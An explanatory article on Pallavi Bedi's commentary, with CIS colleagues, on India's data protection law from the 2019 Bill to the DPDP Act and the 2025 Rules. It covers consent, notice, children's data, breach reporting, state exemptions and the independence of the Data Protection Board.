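# Pallavi Bedi on India's data protection law, from the 2019 Bill to the 2025 Rules

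## Bedi's writings and the law they respond to

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 (the DPDP Act) is India's first general data protection statute. It governs how companies and public bodies handle personal data in digital form, and it gives people some rights over the data others hold about them. Parliament passed it in August 2023, five years after a government committee produced the first draft. Most of its duties do not take effect until May 2027.

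Pallavi Bedi has commented on successive drafts of India's data protection law since 2020 as a researcher at the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS). Pranesh Prakash, once its policy director, described CIS as a non-profit in Bangalore that does research and policy advocacy. CIS's *Pallavi Bedi* page also lists papers on health IDs and on India's digital health policies during Covid-19. In 2024, she was one of three CIS researchers who responded to a draft law on digital competition.

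### Who owes what to whom

When a shopping app stores a customer's name, address and past orders, the customer is the data principal under the Act, meaning the person the data is about. The company behind the app is the data fiduciary, because it decides why and how to use the data. The equivalent terms in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) are "data subject" and "controller". A cloud-hosting firm that stores the orders on the company's behalf is a data processor.

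Most of the duties are ones the company owes the customer, and the government's explainer, the Press Information Bureau's *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025), describes them. Before relying on consent, the company must give the customer a separate notice that clearly states why it wants the data. The customer may refuse consent or withdraw it later. The company must keep the data safe, and after a breach it must tell the customer without delay what happened, what the effects may be and what it has done about them. The customer can ask for a copy of the data, correct an old address, request deletion in certain situations, or nominate somebody else to exercise these rights. The company must respond within ninety days. If the customer is a child, the company generally needs verifiable consent from a parent or guardian.

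Consent is one of two lawful grounds for using personal data. Anandan (2026), in *India’s GDPR-Inspired Privacy Law Leaves State Power Unchecked*, describes the other, a closed list of "legitimate uses" that do not require the person's consent. Delivering state subsidies is one such use.

The Act creates consent managers, registered companies whose platforms let people give, review and withdraw consent for many apps in one place. Consent managers are accountable to the people who use them. The government may also designate a shopping company a significant data fiduciary, which then has to carry out impact assessments and audits every year.

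Complaints go to the Data Protection Board of India, which will work online. The maximum penalty is ₹250 crore (2.5 billion rupees) for failing to keep reasonable security safeguards, ₹200 crore for failing to report a breach or for violating the duties toward children, and ₹50 crore for other violations by a data fiduciary. Either side can appeal to the Telecom Disputes Settlement and Appellate Tribunal. The customer also has much lighter duties, such as not filing a false or frivolous complaint.

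### From the privacy judgment to the Rules

The Act's constitutional background is *K.S. Puttaswamy v Union of India* (2017), in which the Supreme Court held that privacy is a fundamental right, which the state may restrict only through a law with a legitimate aim and proportionate means. A committee of experts under Justice Srikrishna delivered a report and a draft Personal Data Protection Bill in July 2018. The government took public comments until October 2018, revised the text, and introduced it in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, on 11 December 2019. Bedi's listed writings on the legislation begin with this revised text, the 2019 Bill.

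Three of Bedi's writings appeared together in February 2020. Bedi was the sole author of the first, *Divergence between the General Data Protection Regulation and the Personal Data Protection* (Bedi, 2020), and Amber Sinha edited it. The paper sets matching provisions of the GDPR and the Bill side by side, with comments on the differences. In many of the comments, Bedi found the Indian text weaker. In others, Bedi noted, for instance, that the Bill's definition of profiling covered manual as well as automated processing, and that only the Bill gave people an explicit right to have their data updated.

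The Centre for Internet and Society posted a second comparison at the same time. It adds California's consumer privacy law, which had taken effect that January, and follows charts by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. The post has no byline, but Bedi's author page lists it.

Amber Sinha, Elonnai Hickok, Bedi, Shweta Mohandas and Tanaya Rajwade wrote the third text, *General Comments to the Personal Data Protection Bill 2019* (2020), which makes recommendations. Its eleven numbered points include the criticism that the Bill gave the government too much power and the regulator too little.

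The government withdrew the 2019 Bill in August 2022, after a joint parliamentary committee had reported on it, and released a new draft for comment that November. The 2022 Bill dropped the separate category of sensitive personal data, which in earlier drafts had given stronger protection to information such as health, financial and biometric data. It also replaced the Data Protection Authority proposed in the earlier bills with a Data Protection Board. Bedi and Mohandas wrote the comments that the Centre for Internet and Society (2022) published on 17 December.

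The two published another article together on 4 July 2023, about a breach of CoWIN, the government's Covid-19 vaccination platform. According to a summary on the Centre for Internet and Society's *Internet Governance Blog*, they complained that recent health data policies had failed even to mention the platform. The article predates the DPDP Act of 11 August 2023, so it does not assess the Act.

The Act needs rules before anyone can apply it, and the government published a draft on 3 January 2025. In March, Bedi commented on the draft rule by rule with Vipul Kharbanda, Mohandas, Anubha Sinha and Isha Suri. The government counted 6,915 inputs to the consultation. The final Rules followed in November 2025.

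These comments follow the changing text closely, most clearly on a side issue, the transfer of data abroad. The 2018 and 2019 Bills required companies to store certain data in India. The 2022 Bill dropped this requirement and allowed transfers to countries that the government would name. Bedi and Mohandas welcomed the change but said that some data, such as defence and health data, needed its own limits. The Act instead allows transfers to any country except those the government restricts. In their March 2025 comments for the Centre for Internet and Society, Bedi and her four co-authors objected that the draft Rules seemed to bring back a list of permitted countries, which in their view went beyond what the Act authorised. The final Rules also partly restore local storage by letting the government direct significant data fiduciaries to keep certain categories of data in India.

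No article or press comment by Bedi on the final Rules has turned up. Her only known comments on the Act as passed are in the March 2025 text, where she and her four co-authors discuss the sections the draft Rules are based on. Nearly all of her criticism therefore concerns drafts, and whether a given objection still applies depends on what the government later changed.

CIS posts carry a notice that opinions belong to their individual authors, and that CIS does not subscribe to them unless it says so or a reader can reasonably infer it. The notice is a little odd under the 2022 and 2025 comments, since both open by calling them CIS's own. Where five people signed a text, readers can't tell from it who drafted which point, so a recommendation in the *General Comments* should be attributed to Rajwade as much as to Bedi.

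### When the law takes effect

Bedi and various co-authors twice criticised the 2019 Bill for omitting the 2018 draft's timetable, even though the Bill left 25 provisions for the government to complete through rules and another 19 for the regulator to complete through regulations. The 2018 draft had required the government to choose a starting date within twelve months of enactment and establish the regulator within three months of that date. Most of the law would then take effect eighteen months after the starting date.

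Sinha and colleagues feared that without deadlines neither politicians nor industry would have much reason to make the law work. They cited the Cyber Appellate Tribunal, which was established in 2006, virtually stopped functioning when its last chairperson retired in 2011, and was merged into another tribunal in 2017. They asked for fixed deadlines, especially for setting up the regulator, and for penalties to be phased in, with warnings for first-time offenders and those who broke the law by mistake. Bedi and Mohandas repeated the request in 2022 in nearly the same words.

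The Act set no dates for taking effect, and the draft Rules left the main date blank. The final Rules filled it in. They also added an earlier start date for consent managers, as the comparison with the draft in Mondaq's *From Draft to Reality* shows.

| Date | What starts | Final Rules |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | Definitions and the provisions that set up the Board | 1, 2 and 17 to 21 |
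| 13 November 2026 | Registration of consent managers | 4 |
| 13 May 2027 | Rights of data principals, duties of data fiduciaries, the Board's inquiries and penalties | 3, 5 to 16, 22 and 23 |

Official sources differ by a day on the start date. The gazette text, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), is dated 13 November 2025, while the Press Information Bureau gives 14 November. The later stages are timed from the 13th.

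Companies thus get 18 months to prepare, as in the 2018 draft. But the main duties take effect 45 months after enactment, compared with at most 30 under the 2018 timetable. The Rules also lack the gradual penalties that the CIS authors wanted. According to the official statement in IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026), the Board's power to investigate and fine begins on the same day as the duties.

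The second stage opened on schedule. *DPDP Dilemma* (Verma, 2026) dates the start of Rule 4 to 13 November 2026, and the ministry has launched an online portal for applications. Applicants must be companies incorporated in India with a net worth of at least ₹2 crore (20 million rupees). The law firm Trilegal (2025) described the interval before May 2027 as a six-month head start for these businesses. It is unclear how much of that time they can use, because the Board has to approve them and it had no chairperson or members as of 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026).

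Meanwhile, the shopping app's customer depends on older law. Trilegal notes that the Information Technology Act 2000 and the rules under it continue to apply until May 2027. Those rules, which date from 2011, require a company to publish the name and contact details of a grievance officer, who must deal with a complaint within a month.

The DPDP Act's contested amendment to the Right to Information Act, the law through which citizens obtain government records, is already in force. Scroll's *Centre notifies Digital Personal Data Protection Rules 2025* reported that the amendment bars disclosing personal information about public officials even when doing so would serve a larger public interest. The Press Information Bureau disputes this reading, citing another provision of the Right to Information Act that still lets an authority release information when the public interest outweighs the harm.

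The government has amended or clarified the framework at least twice since November 2025. Simpliance's *Notification regarding corrigendum to the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2026) records a correction to the Rules, listed in February 2026. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) covers an order on audits and on consent for children and people with disabilities. Neither seems to have moved the main date, since the official statement that IANS reported later, on 14 November 2026, still gives 13 May 2027. The Supreme Court could still affect what begins that day, because it is considering a constitutional challenge to the Act's exemptions for the state.

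## Consent, notice and the reporting of data breaches

A company that relies on consent must first tell people what it will do with their data. Every version of India's law includes this duty, but the current version requires companies to disclose fewer things than the 2019 Bill did.

### What the notice must contain

The 2019 Bill listed thirteen items that a company's notice had to contain, and let the regulator add more. They included the purpose, the kinds of data, where the company had obtained the data, who might receive it, whether it would go abroad and how long the company would keep it. In *An Annotated Version of the Personal Data Protection Bill 2019* (Sinha, Hickok and colleagues, 2020), Bedi and four co-authors asked that the notice also explain what would happen to someone who refused to provide data or later withdrew consent.

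The 2022 Bill required an "itemised" notice but did not specify in detail what the notice had to contain. In comments for the Centre for Internet and Society that December, Bedi and Mohandas warned that companies might leave out important information and then face penalties without having known what to include. They also warned that people would have to work out for themselves how a company used their data.

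Section 5 of the DPDP Act (India Code, *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023*, 2023) requires the notice to state the data and the purpose, how to withdraw consent or raise a grievance, and how to complain to the Data Protection Board. Rule 3 of the final Rules adds an itemised description of the data, a specific description of the goods or services, and a direct link for withdrawing consent. Neither provision requires the notice to state the source of the data, its recipients, transfers abroad or the retention period. A shopping app must tell a customer that it needs her address to deliver parcels, but it need not say that a hosting firm in another country will store it.

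In March 2025, Bedi and her four co-authors found draft Rule 3 ambiguous. It required that the notice "be presented and be understandable independently", which could mean a separate document or a passage that makes sense on its own. The final Rule keeps the phrase. Its full wording, "independently of any other information", favours a separate document, and the government also interprets it that way in its explainer.

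The 2022 Bill also let people choose to read the notice "in English or any language" listed in the Eighth Schedule to the Constitution. Bedi and Mohandas wanted "and" in place of "or", because people cannot meaningfully consent to a notice they cannot read. The Act kept "or". Since the person chooses the language, a Tamil speaker should be able to insist on Tamil, but a company could still argue that English alone is enough.

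The Act also covers data that companies already hold. Suppose a customer agreed in 2022 that a shopping company could use her phone number for deliveries and promotional texts. When section 5 takes effect on 13 May 2027, the company may keep using the number until she withdraws consent. It must send her a notice "as soon as it is reasonably practicable", for example by email or in the app. A notice sent within a week would clearly comply, but nobody can say in advance whether one delayed until December by disorganised records would. The provision does not cover phone numbers that the company bought from a broker without the owners' consent, so it needs fresh consent or another lawful ground to use those.

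The 2025 comments objected to this undefined deadline, but the final Rules did not fix it. In 2020, Bedi had noticed a similar gap in the 2019 Bill, which used nearly the same phrase for data obtained from third parties, where the GDPR allows at most a month. The Rules set exact periods elsewhere. For example, an e-commerce company with at least 20 million registered users in India must erase most of an inactive customer's data after three years and warn the customer 48 hours beforehand.

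### Giving and withdrawing consent

The 2019 Bill required consent to be free, informed, specific, clear and about as easy to withdraw as to give. The Act uses similar terms and limits consent to the data needed for the stated purpose. In one of its examples, a telemedicine app asks for access to a patient's phone contacts. Even if the patient agrees, her consent does not cover the contacts, because the app can provide its service without them.

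Sinha and colleagues worried that when a company added a new use for personal data, people who disliked it would have to accept it or leave the service. They wanted companies to ask for consent again for each new purpose, and to let people refuse uses not directly related to the service. The Act largely meets these requests. Consent covers only the purpose stated in the notice, so a company must give a new notice and get new consent for a new purpose unless another legal ground applies.

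Bedi's objection about withdrawing consent still applies. The 2019 Bill made people bear all the legal consequences of withdrawing consent without a valid reason, and Bedi pointed out that companies had no duty to warn them of those consequences when collecting the data. The Act drops the reference to a valid reason but leaves the consequences with the person, and neither section 5 nor Rule 3 requires a warning. In the Act's example, a shopper who withdraws consent still receives the goods she has paid for, though the company may stop taking new orders from her, but a borrower or a patient could lose more.

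The 2025 comments also recommended that the government bring back "privacy by design", the 2019 Bill's requirement that companies build privacy into their systems from the start, to prevent dark patterns. These are interfaces that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Rule 3 does not address them, but India's consumer regulator does act against them. It fined the online education company PhysicsWallah ₹5 lakh (500,000 rupees) on 1 June 2026, according to Shambhunath Y's *Dark Patterns And Data Protection* (2026). The DPDP Act may cover some of the same designs from May 2027, since consent obtained by trickery is hardly "free" or "unambiguous". The maximum penalty for a general violation of the Act is a thousand times the PhysicsWallah fine.

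Bedi noted in 2020 that the GDPR has no specific provision for consent managers. The 2025 comments welcomed them as a counterpart to account aggregators, which do a similar job in India's financial sector. But the comments also asked how a company would know that someone uses a consent manager, when the company could bypass it, and what the penalty would be.

The final Rules mostly regulate the managers themselves. A manager must not be able to read the data that passes through its platform, must keep records of consent for at least seven years, and must avoid conflicts of interest with the companies it serves. In the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's example, a bank asks a customer for her statement from another bank. She approves the request on the platform, and the other bank sends the statement. Both banks have joined the platform, so each can see that she uses it.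 But Rule 4 and its schedule don't require companies to join or penalise those that bypass the manager. Registration also depends on a Board that Chaudhary (2026), in *India's Data Protection Board*, called "absent in fact".

### Processing without consent

The 2022 Bill introduced the term "deemed consent" for processing that needs no actual consent. Bedi and Mohandas thought the label would confuse people and companies. They also criticised the Bill for not saying whether a person could withdraw deemed consent or had the same rights as someone who had given actual consent, and for using examples that did not address the absence of notice.

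The Act drops the term and lists nine "legitimate uses" instead. The first covers data that a person volunteers without objecting to its use, as when a pharmacy customer asks for a receipt by text message. She can end this use by telling the company to stop. The others include court orders, medical emergencies, epidemics, disasters and employment. Because the duty to give notice applies to requests for consent, most of these uses require no notice, and the statutory right to withdraw consent does not apply to them either. Renaming the category therefore resolved only part of the objection. The Act does at least limit the uses to those it lists. In 2020, Sinha and colleagues asked the government to remove credit scoring and search engines from the purposes that might not need consent, and neither is a separate ground in the Act.

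The more serious dispute is over the government's own use of data. The GDPR lets public bodies process personal data when they need it for a task in the public interest or to exercise official authority. The 2019 Bill let the State process data needed for any function authorised by law that involved providing services or benefits, or issuing licences and certificates. Bedi concluded that the Indian State had a "much wider ambit", with no guidelines to restrict it.

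That contrast was somewhat exaggerated. The GDPR's wording is also broad, and Bedi left out the Bill's limit to services, benefits and permits when saying that the State could use data for "any function" of Parliament or a state legislature. A separate ground, however, covered processing necessary under any law. Bedi's description fits the Act better than the Bill, because section 7(c) allows the State to process data for "any function under any law" without the 2019 Bill's condition that the processing be necessary.

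The Srikrishna committee had defended letting the State process data without consent, arguing that the State is more to its citizens than a party to a contract. There is also a practical case, as in the Act's example of a pregnant woman who enrols in a maternity programme, where the government may then use her data to check whether she qualifies for other benefits. Sinha and colleagues accepted that the State would sometimes need data without consent, but they wanted such processing to meet a test of proportionality as well as necessity. They also wanted the authorities to name the services concerned instead of exempting all of them.

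For benefits and services, the government has partly met them. Section 7(b) applies only to benefits prescribed in the Rules, and only if the person has already consented to the use of her data for some government benefit or the data comes from an official database that the government has notified. But Rule 5 covers anything provided under a law, under government policy or with public money, which excludes very little. The attached standards require officials to use only necessary data, keep it secure and inform the person. *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law* (Chakravarty, 2026) criticises the lack of an express proportionality test in these standards. The standards also do not cover the broader ground in section 7(c), or the agencies that the government can exempt from the Act entirely.

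### The end of "sensitive personal data"

The 2019 Bill required companies to get explicit consent to process sensitive personal data, including data on health, caste and religion. Companies had to warn people of any use likely to cause significant harm and let them consent to different uses separately. The exception that let employers process personal data without consent did not cover sensitive personal data.

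Bedi and Mohandas could find no clear reason why the 2022 Bill removed the category, and the Act did not restore it. The loss matters more where the Act requires no consent than where it does, because consent to the use of any kind of data must be given by a clear affirmative action. Section 7(i) lets employers use personal data without consent for employment purposes or to protect themselves from loss or liability, and it makes no exception for a worker's medical records.

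The 2011 rules still recognise sensitive data as a category, but it will end in May 2027 with the repeal of those rules, which Nishith Desai Associates' *A New Dawn* describes. The 2025 comments proposed requiring significant data fiduciaries to obtain explicit consent, to recover a little of the category's protection.

### Children

Both Bills and the Act generally require a parent's consent for anyone under 18. The GDPR sets the age at 16 and lets member states lower it to 13. The Srikrishna committee warned in its white paper that a limit of 18 was not feasible when so many Indian internet users were minors, and that it could discourage them from using the internet to learn and express themselves. But the committee chose 18 in its later report, because consent to data use often comes with a contract, and 18 is the minimum age for making contracts.

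Bedi and Mohandas objected in 2022 that this treats a five-year-old and a seventeen-year-old alike. They pointed out that Indian children may do non-hazardous work from the age of 14 and that criminal law takes maturity into account. They wrote that the Penal Code exempted every child under 12, but it exempted all children only under seven. Between seven and 12, the outcome depended on the child's maturity, which supports their argument even better. They wanted graduated age thresholds based on maturity and cited the United Kingdom's Age Appropriate Design Code, which sets fifteen standards for online services that children are likely to use.

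They proposed treating services aimed at children as significant data fiduciaries and letting guardians complain to the Board on a child's behalf. They said the government could lower the age of consent once those protections were in place. They didn't propose a specific age, but they cited the MP Ritesh Pandey, who had argued for 14 partly because requiring parental consent can keep young women offline.

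Supporters of strict parental consent point to the dangers children face online. Kennedy (2026), in *What India's Online Child Safety Rules Must Get Right*, lists grooming, harmful content and services designed to hold children's attention for hours, but thinks consent becomes a problem when it is the only way to get access. Gaur (2026), in *Protecting children in the digital age*, adds behavioural tracking and fraud, and observes that many parents approve requests mechanically.

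That last point suggests that parental consent may not be the Act's most useful protection for children. DSCI's *Insight Brief on DPDP Rules* summarises section 9 as also barring companies from tracking children, monitoring their behaviour or targeting advertising at them. This ban works even if parents pay no attention. However, the Act uses one definition of "child" for both protections, so simply lowering the age to 16 would expose older teenagers to targeted advertising. A graduated system would need at least two age limits.

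The draft Rules gave companies two ways to verify parents. They could use reliable details of age and identity that they already held, or obtain these details from the parent or through a digital token. In 2025, Bedi and her co-authors objected that both methods assumed considerable digital literacy. Since children and adults can lie about their age or relationship, platforms might have to check every user, which would end anonymous access. Parents might also have to hand over more data than necessary.

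The final Rule 10 keeps both methods. A token may reduce the amount of data shared, because an authorised body can confirm a parent's age and identity without the parent sending documents to the platform. The worry about anonymity is harder to dismiss. In all the Rule's examples, the child or the parent volunteers that the account is for a child. A platform that relies on such statements will miss children who lie, and it can catch them only by checking adults too. The Rule also requires proof only that the supposed parent is an identifiable adult, not that the adult is the child's parent.

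The other changes are modest. The final Rules deal with children and people with disabilities separately, which DSCI's *FAQs on Children and PwD personal data* describes as clearer than the draft's combined rule. Healthcare providers and schools have conditional exemptions, so a school may, for example, track pupils for educational activities or their safety. Sinha and colleagues recommended in 2020 that fresh consent be required when a child turns 18, but Rule 10 does not require it. It is also unclear who exercises a child's rights. ELP's *Processing of children's personal data under the DPDP Act* (2025) raises the question of whether they belong to the child, the parent or both, whereas a guide published by Chambers assigns them to parents and guardians.

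The 2026 order that clarified consent for children, which India Briefing calls the Removal of Difficulties Order, could not have changed the age limit. The government can use such orders to resolve difficulties in applying the Act, but not to contradict it. The Act defines a child as someone under 18, so only Parliament can lower that age.

The larger proposal in the 2025 paper was to take children's data out of the Act and write a separate law on children's digital rights, which could cover the design of services as well as consent. But the present Act took five years to go from first draft to passage, and removing children from it before a replacement exists would leave them with less protection than adults. A new law might also be no more permissive than the Act. Chambers reports that the state of Karnataka has announced a social media ban for under-16s.

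### Telling people about a breach

Under the 2019 Bill, a company had to report a data breach to the regulator only if the breach was likely to cause "harm". The regulator then decided whether the people affected should be told, considering how severe the harm might be and whether those people needed to act. Harm included bodily injury, financial loss, humiliation, discriminatory treatment and unexpected surveillance.

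Sinha and colleagues objected that several of these terms were subjective and that the Bill gave no guidance on interpreting them. People would find harm difficult to prove, yet they had to show actual or likely harm to complain to a company, and actual harm to claim compensation. Sinha and colleagues wanted disclosure to individuals to be mandatory, with narrow exceptions such as national security, mainly because people can take precautions suited to their own situation, which a regulator may not understand. A company may regard the leak of a single home address as trivial, even though it could be an emergency for a customer hiding from a violent former partner.

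The 2022 Bill narrowed the definition of harm to a closed list that left out surveillance. Bedi and Mohandas asked for an open list so that the law could cover unforeseen harms. This was reasonable in itself, but an open list would have made harm an even less predictable threshold.

The Act does not define harm and sets no harm threshold for reporting breaches, so a company must inform both the Board and every affected person of any personal data breach. Rule 7 requires it to do so without delay and to send the Board a detailed account within 72 hours, unless the Board allows longer. This is close to what the authors requested in 2020, which included a time limit.

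In 2025, however, Bedi and her co-authors recommended in the Centre for Internet and Society's comments that companies report every breach to the Board, but tell individuals only about those likely to put them at high risk, depending on gravity and materiality. Otherwise, they argued, companies would have to notify people of isolated breaches that might not affect them. They also thought that reporting "without delay" could be impractical.

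They also pointed out that a company could comply with the draft by reporting that it had done nothing to limit the damage. Under the final Rule 7, companies still have to report mitigation measures "if any". Rule 6 requires safeguards that allow companies to investigate unauthorised access and prevent it from recurring, but these do not necessarily help people whose data has already leaked.

Under both the 2020 and 2025 positions, the regulator would no longer depend on a company's judgement of harm to learn of a breach, but the two conflict on telling individuals. "High risk" is no clearer than "harm" unless the law defines it. The company would presumably make the first decision, and it has more reason than a regulator to keep quiet, so the customer whose address was leaked might never find out.

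The 2025 comments do not mention the change of position. Bedi and Mohandas are the only people who signed both texts, so the new co-authors may have influenced it. The law had also changed. In 2020 the danger was that people would hear too little about breaches, whereas the draft Rules had no filter on which breaches people were told about, and people who receive constant trivial warnings may ignore a serious one. The GDPR uses a high-risk threshold to decide when people must be told, which Bedi had described without objection in a solo comparison in 2020.

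The two positions could be reconciled if the Rules listed breaches that always count as high risk, such as leaked passwords, health records or home addresses, and if the Board could order a company to notify people when it had wrongly decided not to. The 2025 comments propose neither safeguard. The government kept the duty to tell everyone, so from May 2027 the company will have to notify the customer about the single leaked address.

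## Government exemptions and the independence of the regulator

The rules on consent and breaches protect people only where the Act applies, and the government can exempt its own agencies from it. Bedi and co-authors objected to this power in 2020 and 2022, mostly on constitutional grounds. They also objected that successive drafts made the regulator more dependent on the government.

### Clause 35 and the Puttaswamy test

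The *Puttaswamy* judgment requires any restriction on privacy to have a basis in law, a legitimate aim and proportionate means. Sinha and colleagues assessed proportionality using a four-part standard from a 2016 Supreme Court case. The measure must have a legitimate goal and be a suitable way of reaching it. There must also be no less restrictive measure that would work equally well, and the effect on the person must not be disproportionate.

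They applied the test to Clause 35 of the 2019 Bill, which let the central government exempt any government agency from any or all of the Bill's provisions by written order. The government only had to consider the exemption "necessary or expedient" for India's sovereignty, the security of the State, friendly relations with other countries or public order, or to prevent incitement to related offences.

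The authors argued that such an order is not a law. The 2018 draft had allowed processing for state security only if it was necessary, proportionate, and authorised by an Act of Parliament that laid down a procedure. They also cited a passage from the Supreme Court's later judgment on Aadhaar, the national biometric ID, according to which an encroachment on a fundamental right "cannot be sustained by an executive notification". The government could reply that an order under Clause 35 would itself rest on an Act of Parliament, as orders to tap telephones do. Much then depends on how tightly that Act limits the government.

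National security is undisputedly a legitimate aim, but the lead judgment in *Puttaswamy* ties the legitimate-aim requirement to the constitutional guarantee against arbitrary state action. Older cases also require a statute that gives officials discretion to include clear guidelines for using it, and Clause 35 had none. The clause's term "expedient" also sets a low standard, since an exemption can be convenient without being necessary.

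Clause 35 looks weakest on proportionality. Suppose the government wants an intelligence agency to trace a bomb-maker's contacts without alerting them. It could exempt that one investigation from the duties of notice and access. But the clause would also have let it exempt the whole agency from every duty, including the duty to keep data secure, without considering the narrower option.

The clause mentioned a "procedure, safeguards and oversight mechanism", but left all of them to later rules. Sinha and colleagues argued that this made it difficult to tell whether an exemption served a legitimate or proportionate purpose. A court could examine the rules once they existed, but by then an agency might have used people's data for years without their knowing they had anything to challenge. The government could also loosen its own safeguards without a new Act of Parliament.

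### Bedi's comparison with Article 23 of the GDPR

In the solo 2020 paper, Bedi compared Clause 35 with Article 23 of the GDPR, which lets EU member states restrict people's data rights. Under Article 23, a restriction must be made through a legislative measure and be necessary and proportionate. The measure must also contain safeguards against abuse and require that people be told about the restriction, unless telling them would defeat the restriction's purpose. The 2019 Bill had none of these requirements.

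Some of Bedi's other contrasts between the Bill and the GDPR are less convincing. Bedi wrote that the GDPR, unlike the Bill, lists specific grounds for restrictions, but Clause 35 also had a list, and the GDPR's is longer and includes economic and financial interests. The comparison also makes European limits on government look stronger than they are. The GDPR does not apply to member states' own national security activities, so European intelligence agencies answer mainly to national law, and a separate directive governs the police.

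Bedi also criticised Clause 36, which waived many duties for anyone processing data to prevent or investigate "any offence or any other contravention of any law". The GDPR limits the equivalent ground to criminal offences. Bedi feared that even a breach of contract might count. That seems unlikely, but a minor licensing violation would count. Section 17(1)(c) of the DPDP Act keeps nearly the same wording.

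### From Clause 18 to section 17

The exemption lost safeguards as the text changed.

| Text | How the exemption is made | Limits in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 draft, clause 42 | Parliament passes a law | Procedure set by that law; processing necessary and proportionate |
| 2019 Bill, clause 35 | Government issues a written order | "Necessary or expedient"; safeguards left to rules |
| 2022 Bill, clause 18 | Government issues a notification | Listed state interests; no proportionality test |
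| DPDP Act, section 17(2)(a) | Government issues a notification | Listed state interests; no proportionality test |

In their 2022 comments for the Centre for Internet and Society, Bedi and Mohandas objected that Clause 18 omitted proportionality, reasonableness and fairness, and that it provided for no review. The Srikrishna committee had envisaged a district judge reviewing such orders in advance. By contrast with Clause 18, India's rules on intercepting telephone calls and internet traffic provided for a review committee, which met at least every two months and could set aside an order and have copies of the intercepted material destroyed, although it consisted of civil servants and so was hardly independent.

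Clause 18 also let the State keep personal data after the data had served its purpose. The Act retains this permission in section 17(4), which covers all state bodies, not only exempted agencies. Section 17(2)(a) also goes further by exempting the central government when it processes data received from an exempted agency.

If the government exempts an agency, people cannot use the Act to see the files it holds on them or to correct a mistaken identity in those files. The agency does not have to tell them if their files leak, and they cannot complain to the Board.

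Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for information technology, defended the 2022 Bill by saying that the government would access people's data only in exceptional circumstances such as national security, pandemics and natural disasters. The last two are poor arguments for a total exemption, because section 7 of the Act already lets the State use data without consent in epidemics and disasters, and leaves other duties in place. National security is a better argument, since an agency can't show a suspect his own file. But this justifies lifting the duties of notice and access, not the duty to protect the file from hackers. Section 17(1)(c) makes this distinction for criminal investigations, lifting most duties but keeping the one on security.

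Justice Srikrishna, whose committee wrote the 2018 draft, warned in 2019 that the government's revised version could turn India into an "Orwellian state". Anandan likewise concluded in a 2026 article that the Act leaves state power unchecked.

No court is known to have ruled on the exemption. Venkatesh Nayak, a right-to-information activist, challenged it and several other provisions in February 2026, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026). The Supreme Court referred the case to a larger bench on 16 February but refused to suspend the Act, Jain reported in *'Some Creases To Be Ironed Out,' Supreme Court Refers Pleas Challenging DPDP* (2026).

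Three judges heard the petitions on 7 August. Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to DPDP Act* reports that they spent most of the hearing on the amendment to the Right to Information Act, and that the Solicitor General promised to justify the legislation in writing within two weeks. The Court issued another notice to the government in October and listed the next hearing for 17 November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Notice to Centre on Plea Challenging Data Protection Law* (2026).

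*SC Hears Petitions Challenging DPDP Act Provisions Diluting the RTI* (2026), by the law firm Fox Mandal, sets out arguments on surveillance that resemble those of the CIS authors. The petitioners say section 17 permits disproportionate surveillance because it provides for no objective scrutiny or review. In a connected petition, Geeta Sheshu and another petitioner also object to the Act's departures from the Srikrishna report and to the Board's dependence on the government. Section 17 does not take effect until May 2027, so the judges have no actual exemption to examine yet.

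### Secret demands for data

The government can also obtain data from companies. The 2019 Bill would have let it demand anonymised and other non-personal data to improve services and policy. Sinha and colleagues wanted to replace this clause with a separate agreement with each company. The Act has no equivalent clause, but section 36 lets the central government require companies, online intermediaries and the Board to provide information, including personal data, for the purposes of the Act.

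Draft Rule 22 set out how the government would use this power. In their 2025 comments for the Centre for Internet and Society, Bedi and her four co-authors called it an "omnibus" provision that ignored necessity and proportionality. They thought it weakened the Act's principles that companies should collect only the data they need and use it only for the stated purpose. They also asked the government to clarify whether only authorities already designated by law could use the rule.

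Like the draft, the final version, Rule 23, relies on a schedule of purposes and authorised officials. One purpose, deciding which companies to designate as significant data fiduciaries, is a narrow regulatory task. The others are far broader, covering the State's use of personal data for sovereignty or security, and for any function or disclosure obligation under any law. For security demands, the official may come from an agency exempted under section 17, so such an agency could use the Act to collect people's data while owing them none of the Act's duties. The schedule partly answers the authors' question about who may make a demand, but it doesn't require the official to show that the demand is proportionate.

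The authors also objected to the draft's secrecy provision, which let the government forbid a company to disclose a demand, although section 36 does not mention confidentiality. They quoted *State of U.P. v Raj Narain*, a 1975 Supreme Court judgment on the public's right to know what officials do. The quotation supports their objection less than they suggest, because it warns against secrecy in matters that have no repercussions for public security. The draft allowed secrecy only where disclosure was likely to harm India's sovereignty and integrity or the security of the State.

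Their proposed remedy is more convincing. They accepted that some demands must stay secret, but wanted a supervisory body to check whether the secrecy was lawful. Rule 23(2) provides no such check. It keeps the security condition and makes clear that the company may not tell the affected person without the official's written permission. If an official demands a customer's address and order history from a shopping app on these terms, the customer cannot contest the demand because she never learns of it. The company knows about the demand but may have little reason to contest it for her.

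The authors probably misread draft Rule 14, on foreign transfers, when they objected that it exceeded the Act by creating a list of permitted countries. The draft let the government set conditions for making data available to a foreign state or its agencies, and the final Rule 15 does the same while stating that companies may transfer data abroad. One could still argue that such conditions exceed section 16, which only mentions restricting transfers to countries that the government names.

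### From an Authority to a Board

The regulator matters more when the government has wide powers, since many complaints will concern public hospitals, welfare offices and other state bodies still subject to the Act. Sinha and colleagues found that the 2019 Bill had already moved powers from the proposed Data Protection Authority to the government. Under the 2018 draft, the Authority could add new categories of sensitive personal data, and it alone could designate significant data fiduciaries. The 2019 Bill instead let the government add those categories and designate social media companies as significant data fiduciaries, though the government had to consult others.

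The 2019 Bill also changed who selected the Authority's members. Under the 2018 draft, the Chief Justice of India or another Supreme Court judge headed the selection committee. Under the 2019 Bill, the committee consisted of three senior civil servants. Bedi's comparison recorded this composition, but the accompanying comment was only that India would have one central authority, while EU states may have several.

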